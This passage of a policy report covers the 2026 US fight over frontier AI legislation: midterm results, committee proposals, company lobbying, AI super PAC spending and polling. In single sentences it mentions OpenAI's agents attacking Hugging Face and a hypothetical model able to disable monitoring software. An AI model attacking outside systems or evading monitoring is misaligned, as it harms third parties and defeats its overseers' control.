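| Thune–Cruz–Klobuchar draft | Yes | In dispute | No published text |
| Warner's bill | Yes | Reviewers with access 45 days before release | Stopped by Cruz's objection |
| White House Accord | No | Auditors hired by the companies | Auditors due by December 31 |
| Cantwell's framework | Yes, if Congress enacts it | Government and outside testers, plus auditors | No bill text |

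### The midterm elections

Democrats won majorities in both chambers on November 3. They could hold as many as 56 Senate seats after victories in Kansas, Mississippi and Texas, according to a letter from Senator Hickenlooper's office (2026). With 56 seats, they would need four Republican votes to end a filibuster, down from 13 in the outgoing Senate.

The change also means that Cruz will lose the power to decide which AI bills the Commerce Committee marks up, and Cantwell may take back the chair. A Democratic majority leader will control the floor schedule. Cruz can still block requests for unanimous consent, as he did with Hawley's and Warner's.

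This gave Democrats a good reason not to settle during the lame-duck session, much as Republicans had seen no need to hurry in December 2024. Cruz had spoken of a markup after the election, but the committee does not appear to have marked up the negotiated bill by early December.

Trump will remain president until January 2029 and can veto any bill. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 67 senators if all of them vote, so the Democrats would need 11 Republicans. They could attach AI rules to the annual defence bill to make a veto more awkward, but Trump might veto it anyway. He vetoed the defence bill in December 2020, partly because it did not repeal Section 230, and Congress overrode him.

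#### Did voters ask for this?

More than half of midterm voters said AI and data centers had weighed heavily in how they voted, according to NBC exit polls cited by Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, observes that AI was rarely the headline issue of the campaign. Both can be true, since the poll combined AI with data centers, and a voter angry about electricity bills could have given the same answer as one who feared a rogue model.

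A Quinnipiac poll gives clearer evidence that the public wants some regulation. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) reports that 91 percent of Americans polled said the country should establish safety guardrails for AI, and 74 percent said they did not trust the leaders of AI companies. But "guardrails" could mean anything from Trump's accord to a licence, so the result does little to settle the questions that divided the negotiators. It does suggest that senators who vote for a moderate safety law have little to fear from voters.

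### The argument over a new committee

Several Democrats thought the Senate's own structure was part of the problem. On the day of the standstill, Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico called for a bipartisan Senate select committee on AI (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). Ruben Gallego of Arizona also proposed such a committee in a letter to Senate leaders. According to his office, he wanted it to hold hearings on national security and study AI's effects on workers, children, elections and energy.

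John Hickenlooper of Colorado took up the proposal after the election. The Democrats were choosing their majority leader for the new Congress, and Chris Van Hollen of Maryland was challenging Chuck Schumer. On November 19 Hickenlooper wrote to both men that the Senate was acting "too slowly" on AI. He asked for a plan from the first day, including outside evaluations of models and measures against cyber and biological risks. He also suggested considering a ban on recursive self-improvement. He thought a select committee with enough power and resources could help the Senate keep up.

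Giella reported on November 23 that Van Hollen preferred a bipartisan joint committee of the Senate and House. He argued that AI affects every standing committee, and wanted the new body to draw on a range of experts and develop legislation. The existing committees would keep oversight of their own parts of the industry. He also promised mandatory independent evaluations of the leading AI companies, and wanted to bring back the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on technical questions until lawmakers stopped funding it in 1995.

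Schumer had been working for months with incoming committee chairs and other members on an AI agenda so they could "hit the ground running" in January, his spokesperson said. This was an argument for using the Senate's existing committees.

A select committee would be easier to create than a joint committee, because the Senate can do it without the House. Joint committees normally can't send bills to the floor, so Commerce would still have to mark up any bill that Van Hollen's joint committee drafted. The Senate could let a select committee send bills to the floor, but Commerce and other committees would then have to give up some of their own power.

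The strongest argument for a new committee is expertise. A permanent staff that understood AI testing could have helped the September negotiators, but it could hardly have settled the political question of how much federal regulation was worth the loss of state laws. A new committee would also need members, staff and rules before it could begin, and Democrats said they wanted to move quickly.

Hickok and Rotenberg, of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research and advocacy group, were more concerned about secrecy. They had objected in June 2023 to Schumer's plan for off-the-record meetings on AI, and thought his closed forums were a serious mistake. Their criticism also applies to the Thune–Cruz–Klobuchar talks. Negotiators often need privacy to make concessions, but the three senators published nothing, and the public learned about their draft mostly from unnamed aides and a lobbyist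 who had access to it.

### The position in December 2026

The leadership race was still unsettled in late November. Sixteen senators publicly supported Schumer and six supported Van Hollen, according to figures from The 29th Vote that Giella cites. Three more opposed Schumer without backing an alternative, and about 31 had not clearly taken a side. Both candidates had promised to make AI a priority, so the result will affect how the Senate works on AI more than whether it does.

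Some Democrats and their allies wanted to go well beyond the terms of the September talks. Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent, wanted Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. On December 7, Elissa Slotkin of Michigan called for an immediate pause on developing advanced models and building data centers (Popli, 2026, *Slotkin Calls for Pause on Advanced AI Development, Chip Sales to China*). "Republicans had their shot and they did absolutely nothing," she said. That is a fair description of Congress's legislative record on frontier AI, but it leaves out Thune and Cruz's months of negotiation with Klobuchar.

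A pause would be much harder to pass than mandatory testing. Republicans who balked at letting the government test models are unlikely to support stopping their development, and Schumer's spokesperson still talked about keeping America "at the forefront of innovation". Smith expects the new Congress to bring tougher oversight and perhaps a federal standard, but thinks differing state laws will remain. Several Democratic drafts already leave stricter state laws in place, so Republicans who want preemption will have less to bargain with in January than they had in September.

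## Campaigns by AI companies and safety groups

AI companies, investors and advocacy groups lobbied on almost every bill, but they never divided cleanly into two sides. Anthropic supported California's frontier AI law, while several technology trade groups opposed it. In the 2026 elections, political committees that wanted stronger AI rules outspent those that wanted lighter ones.

### What the companies asked for

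| | SB 1047 (2024) | Moratorium (2025) | SB 53 (2025) | Federal law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Opposed | Wanted relief from state laws | Mild welcome after signing | Licensing in 2023, a light touch in 2025, tougher rules in 2026 |
| Anthropic | Cautious support after amendments | Opposed | Endorsed | Transparency rules that could replace state ones |
| Google | Concerned | Reportedly lobbied for it | No clear position | Preemption for frontier models |
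| Meta | Objected | Reportedly lobbied for it | Called it a positive step | National rules |
| Microsoft | No clear position | Reportedly lobbied for it | No clear position | A permanent AI Safety Institute |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Opposed | Supported | Objected to states regulating development | One law overriding the states |

In August 2024, when SB 1047 was close to passing in California, OpenAI (2024) wrote to the bill's author, Scott Wiener, to oppose it and said the company supported federal regulation. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, argued that only a "clear federal framework" would keep the United States ahead of rivals such as China, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticised any of the bill's provisions.

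Google and Meta also wrote to Wiener, and Meta warned that the bill would make California a bad place to develop AI, ThePrint reported. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with large AI investments, argued that the bill would burden start-ups for little benefit. Anthropic had offered to support the bill if legislators amended it, and they adopted many but not all of its proposed changes. Anthropic (2024) then told Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but that it was "not certain of this".

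In March 2025, OpenAI and Google both asked the White House for federal preemption in comments on Trump's planned AI strategy. When the moratorium reached the Senate that summer, the companies mostly left the public argument to trade associations. The Senate Commerce Committee published endorsements from groups such as the US Chamber of Commerce and the Consumer Technology Association, which wanted the full ten-year moratorium, but none from a leading AI developer. It also published one from the American Innovators Network, a start-up group that Andreessen Horowitz helped to found. The Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft were also pressing senators to pass the moratorium.

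ITI, the trade association that had helped lead the 2024 campaign for the AI Safety Institute, also supported Cruz's program. These positions were consistent because the institute would have written voluntary standards, while the moratorium would have paused binding state ones.

Anthropic broke with the other companies. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in the New York Times in June 2025 that a ten-year moratorium was too blunt when AI was changing so fast. He wanted a federal transparency standard instead, and accepted that it could replace state laws. Three months later the company endorsed SB 53. Anthropic said the bill would legally require practices that it, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft already followed, and would spare smaller companies.

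The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed SB 53, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. TechNet, the California Chamber of Commerce and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Google and Meta, opposed it unless legislators amended it. After the bill passed, Meta called it a positive step and OpenAI welcomed the chance to align it with federal rules. SB 53 posed less risk to the companies than SB 1047 had, because it mainly required them to publish and follow safety plans that most of them already had.

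OpenAI's position on federal law changed the most. In 2023, Altman asked senators to create a licensing agency. In May 2025, he told Cruz's committee that requiring government approval before a release would be disastrous for American leadership. By September 2026, after its agents had attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI was offering to help Hawley write a law that raised safety standards. The attack probably explains part of that last change. As far as the public record shows, OpenAI has not endorsed any of Hawley's bills.

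### Lobbying in Washington

Companies must tell Congress every three months how much they spent on federal lobbying and which subjects they raised. They don't have to say how much they spent on each bill.

Two counts for the second quarter of 2026 differ somewhat, in millions of dollars:

| Company | Axios | Issue One |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | 5.99 | Nearly 6 |
| Google or its parent, Alphabet | 3.57 | 5.3 |
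| Microsoft | 2.69 | About 3 |
| Anthropic | – | 1.97 |
| OpenAI | 1.2 | 1.2 |

The first column comes from Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) and the second from Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026). Issue One, which campaigns against the influence of money in politics, counted all of Alphabet, which probably explains the largest gap between the columns. It also found that these five companies and the chipmaker Nvidia paid for 324 lobbyists that quarter, about two for every three members of Congress.

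Frontier AI developers are new to lobbying. Anthropic began in March 2024. In the first quarter of 2026, it spent $1.6 million and OpenAI spent $1 million, both records at the time, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), by the government watchdog POGO, put the combined spending of OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia at about $7.5 million in the third quarter, up 23 percent from the second. That implies a second-quarter total of about $6.1 million, but Issue One's figures for the same three companies add up to only $4.4 million, so the two groups evidently count spending differently.

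Lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*.

These totals are a poor guide to the effort behind any one bill. Axios found that OpenAI's filing for the second quarter of 2026 covered copyright, cloud computing, cybersecurity and privacy. Anthropic was dealing with Commerce Department export controls that quarter, and its models went offline while it negotiated. POGO cites a count of at least 99 AI bills in the current Congress, and a lobbyist could have been working on any of them.

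Meta's lobbying spending fell in the quarter when the moratorium reached the Senate. It spent $5.8 million between April and June 2025, down from $8 million the previous quarter, according to Axios' *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying spending* (2025). Meta may still have lobbied hard for the moratorium, since meeting with a few influential senators costs very little.

### Money in the 2026 elections

Super PACs are political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Those focused on AI spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 cycle, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) used a different tracker and counted $72.3 million, of which $27.9 million came from committees that favored light regulation and $44.4 million from those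 that wanted stronger rules.

| Network | Main backers | Results in November |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz ($25 million each); OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna ($25 million) | Lost its three main competitive races; won safe seats |
| Public First | Anthropic ($40 million to its non-profit arm) | Its main Democrats won; most of its Republicans lost |
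| Guardrails Alliance | AI industry employees; unions of teachers and professors | All five candidates it opposed lost |
| Tomorrow Together | Led by Rob Flaherty, formerly of Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign, and Karthik Ganapathy | All six candidates it opposed lost |

Leading the Future started in August 2025 with about $100 million and called for light national rules that would override state laws. Public First wanted stronger safeguards and had separate committees for Democrats and Republicans. Campaign Legal Center's September 2026 report, *The AI Industry's Influence Operation*, found that AI companies, executives and investors had given over $180 million to super PACs and to groups that hide their donors. That total includes Anthropic's money, so it overstates how much the industry spent against regulation.

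#### The Bores primary

The two networks fought hardest over a House seat in New York City. Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written the RAISE Act, ran in the June Democratic primary for the 12th District. Stan reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing him and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

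Leading the Future could therefore say it had helped defeat the author of a frontier AI law, which may have frightened other legislators, but the candidate who won was not an opponent of regulation. Public First lost despite spending nearly twice as much as Leading the Future.

#### The general election

In November, Leading the Future lost the three competitive races that Gage lists. The most expensive was for the Senate in South Carolina, where it backed the Republican Darline Graham. Her brother, the late senator Lindsey Graham, had joined Warren in proposing licenses for large technology platforms. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. Stan puts the network's spending on Graham at $4.8 million, while Gage found $3.2 million in federal filings. The other two races were for House seats in Montana and North Carolina.

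The winners Public First backed included Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53 and will represent San Francisco in the House. Of the five Republicans Gage names, only Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska won. In Florida's 25th District, Leading the Future backed the Democrat Jared Moskowitz, who beat the Republican backed by Public First.

Gage credits Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together with eleven wins out of eleven, which counts the defeat of Senator Jon Husted of Ohio twice because both groups opposed him. Nine of the ten people they defeated were Republicans. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats that year, and Gage warns that the effect of the groups' spending is hard to separate from the Democratic wave.

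The same caution applies to the industry's losses. Alliance for a Better Future, a group that favors AI development, backed losing Republican Senate candidates in Maine, Michigan and Iowa. The Maine candidate, Susan Collins, had helped remove the moratorium from the budget bill in 2025, so the group was not simply rewarding votes for preemption.

Some headlines about the industry's defeat combined AI with cryptocurrency. *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reported that super PACs from the two industries had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the day after the election. But crypto accounted for about $170 million of the $250 million, according to *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026). The crypto network had also spread fairly small sums across many races that its candidates were certain to win, which made its success rate look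 better than it was. Leading the Future also favored safe seats, which received most of the roughly $10 million it spent in the general election.

Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Leading the Future still had more than $20 million after the election and said it would be back in 2028.

### The safety coalition

Several groups that lobby the Senate on AI safety worked on state legislation first. Encode and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund sponsored SB 1047, and Encode also sponsored SB 53. The Future of Life Institute criticized Schumer's 2024 roadmap. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) focuses on Congress, and its president, Brad Carson, also speaks for Public First.

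That connection gives opponents reason to suspect that Anthropic's election money gives it influence over groups that call for tougher rules. But Carson and Amodei disagree on preemption. Amodei would accept it in return for a federal transparency standard, while Carson condemned the preemption in the June 2026 draft.

#### The September letter

On September 16, 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 19 other organisations wrote to Thune, Schumer and the rest of the Senate. They wanted the government, "not AI companies", to set binding safety standards for advanced AI. They asked for mandatory, independent audits, including checks on models before developers use them internally. They also asked Congress to set minimum standards and let states pass stricter laws.

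The signatories called these demands a minimum. They did not specify who should carry out the audits, which models the standards should cover or what should happen to a model that failed. The Senate negotiators' draft already included a duty of care and a power to block unsafe models, so the coalition's clearest conflict with it was over preemption. The letter came when there was little chance left of passing a law before the election.

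Few of the signatories work only on catastrophic risk. Common Sense Media and Design It For Us campaign on children's safety online, and the Institute for Family Studies is a conservative research group. Consumer Reports, Common Cause and Public Citizen also signed. The letter's request was mostly about other dangers, and child safety appeared only as one of several further measures that deserved attention. Bores was one of five individual signatories.

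No labor union signed, although labor groups supported SB 53 and the American Federation of Teachers helped fund Guardrails Alliance. In June, the federation's president, Randi Weingarten, and Sara Nelson of the flight attendants' union had objected to the Obernolte–Trahan draft, according to the Washington Examiner.

#### Would they trade preemption for strong rules?

The coalition's members all backed a federal floor in September, but for different reasons. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group that signed the letter, told the Washington Examiner in June that the Obernolte–Trahan draft gave up state protections "for nothing in return". Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI welcomed the sponsors' effort but thought the states should keep leading.

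The letter's signatories warned against exchanging strong state laws for "weaker federal standards". They did not say whether they would accept stronger federal standards in exchange, so they might be open to such a deal. But they also asked, without conditions, that states keep the right to go further, and a federal ceiling would remove that right however strict the federal rules were.

Supporters of trading preemption for federal safety rules can point out that the California and New York laws mostly require disclosure and incident reports. A federal law with mandatory testing and a power to block releases would do more to prevent a disaster than either state law, even if it replaced both. It would probably need Republican votes. Adam Thierer, who first proposed the moratorium, wrote in October that there would be no compromise unless Cantwell got "serious about preemption", as Hashim and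 Irwin reported.

The main risk is that the federal rules could weaken later. A hostile administration could leave the testing office without staff or decline to block anything, and the states could not step in. Congress could reduce that risk by having preemption expire after a few years or if the federal program stopped working. The June draft limited preemption to three years, but ARI and several allies still rejected the draft. After the Democrats won in November, safety groups had less reason to accept preemption in exchange for federal rules.

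Safety advocates also disagreed about the companies. *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a dispute over whether to persuade developers to stop advancing AI or to make sure that the most responsible ones stay ahead. Advocates who take the second view can more easily welcome Anthropic's election money.

### An antitrust exemption for safety work

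Companies and safety groups did agree on one bill, the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, which Republican Jim Banks of Indiana and Democrat Adam Schiff of California introduced on July 23, 2026. Antitrust law punishes agreements between competitors that restrict competition, and AI developers worry that it could also apply to cooperation on safety. The bill would protect developers that share information or coordinate defences in good faith against certain dangers. These include theft of models, cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and loss of control over advanced AI, according to *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026), from Banks's office.

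The protection would not cover price-fixing, dividing up markets, boycotts or other anticompetitive conduct unrelated to security. Google, Encode, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and the Heritage Foundation supported the bill. So did Alliance for a Better Future, which was spending money on Republican candidates that Democrats hoped to beat.

The easy case is a developer that discovers its model can disable monitoring software and warns its rivals. A harder case is one where the rivals find the same problem and all agree to delay their next models for three months. That would be a coordinated response to a loss-of-control risk, which the bill is meant to allow. But customers would wait longer for better products, and an agreement to hold back output is a classic antitrust offence. Before letting a company join the agreement, its lawyers would want to know whether a court would treat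 it as a safety measure or an antitrust violation.

Gold (2026) reported in September, in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the defence bill earlier in the year. The separate bill does not appear to have moved since its introduction, the only action listed in the American Institute of Physics' *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026). The bill attracted broad support partly because it would allow companies to cooperate without requiring anything of them.

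### What the public wanted

Americans told pollsters they wanted AI rules, but the questions rarely matched the choices before the Senate. In spring 2025 Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology policy group, asked more than 3,000 adults whether the government should maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, or develop AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules. Eighty percent chose the rules and 9 percent chose faster development.

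The question made people choose between two desirable things, so it is better evidence than a question about whether they like safety. But it didn't cover whether Washington or the states should write the rules. Someone who wanted strict federal rules and no state ones would have given the same answer as someone who wanted California to set its own.

In the November exit poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor, but Hiscott and Hendrycks note that larger shares said the same of the cost of living, government corruption and the Iran war. Hashim thinks AI did not decide most people's votes outside certain local races and ballot measures (*What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, 2026).

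Data centers are the AI issue that affects voters most directly. Campaign Legal Center cites a Gallup poll in which 70 percent of Americans opposed building an AI data center in their area, mainly out of concern for the environment and quality of life. A senator could respond by supporting stricter planning rules without taking a position on frontier models.

### Did lobbying block the bills?

The Senate often refused what corporations wanted on AI, although Campaign Legal Center argues that they "tend to get the policies they bought and paid for". It rejected the moratorium 99 to 1, despite support from the country's largest business associations. A later attempt to include preemption in the 2025 defence bill also failed. In 2024, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta and other companies asked Congress to make the AI Safety Institute permanent, but Cruz helped to block the proposal.

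Election money can't explain the earliest failures, because Leading the Future was founded a month after the Senate voted down the moratorium. The group may have made some members more cautious in 2026, but a senator who feared its money could also hope for help from Public First. Steinhauser told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation", but committees on his side, which favored regulation, spent more in the 2026 elections.

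Opponents of the industry have a better argument about bills that never reached a vote. Stopping a bill is much easier than passing one, and a company that opposes a testing requirement may only need to persuade a committee chair not to take it up, which would leave little evidence. Issue One says that in 2026 Meta tried to insert legal immunity into a children's online safety bill, and that the White House intervened to spare Mark Zuckerberg and Google's Sundar Pichai from testifying at a Senate hearing. If accurate, both episodes show considerable influence, but they concern children's safety, and no comparable evidence appears to be public for Hawley's testing bill or the Romney group's plan.

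Disagreement among lawmakers is much better documented. Cruz objected to AI regulation in articles, speeches and amendments, and sometimes acted against the stated wishes of the largest developers. Many Democrats rejected the FRONTIER Act because of preemption, and Hashim and Irwin report that party leaders also resented Trahan for proposing it without them. In September the Senate negotiators could not agree on who should test a model.

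The two explanations overlap, because lobbyists spend much of their time helping politicians who already agree with them. Cruz's warnings about China and a patchwork of state laws were also the industry's main arguments. A lobbyist who gave him examples, or helped persuade his colleagues, could have affected the debate without changing his mind. The public record contains good evidence that companies kept preemption on the agenda after its defeat in 2025, but much weaker evidence that they, rather than the senators' own disagreements, stopped Congress from regulating frontier AI.
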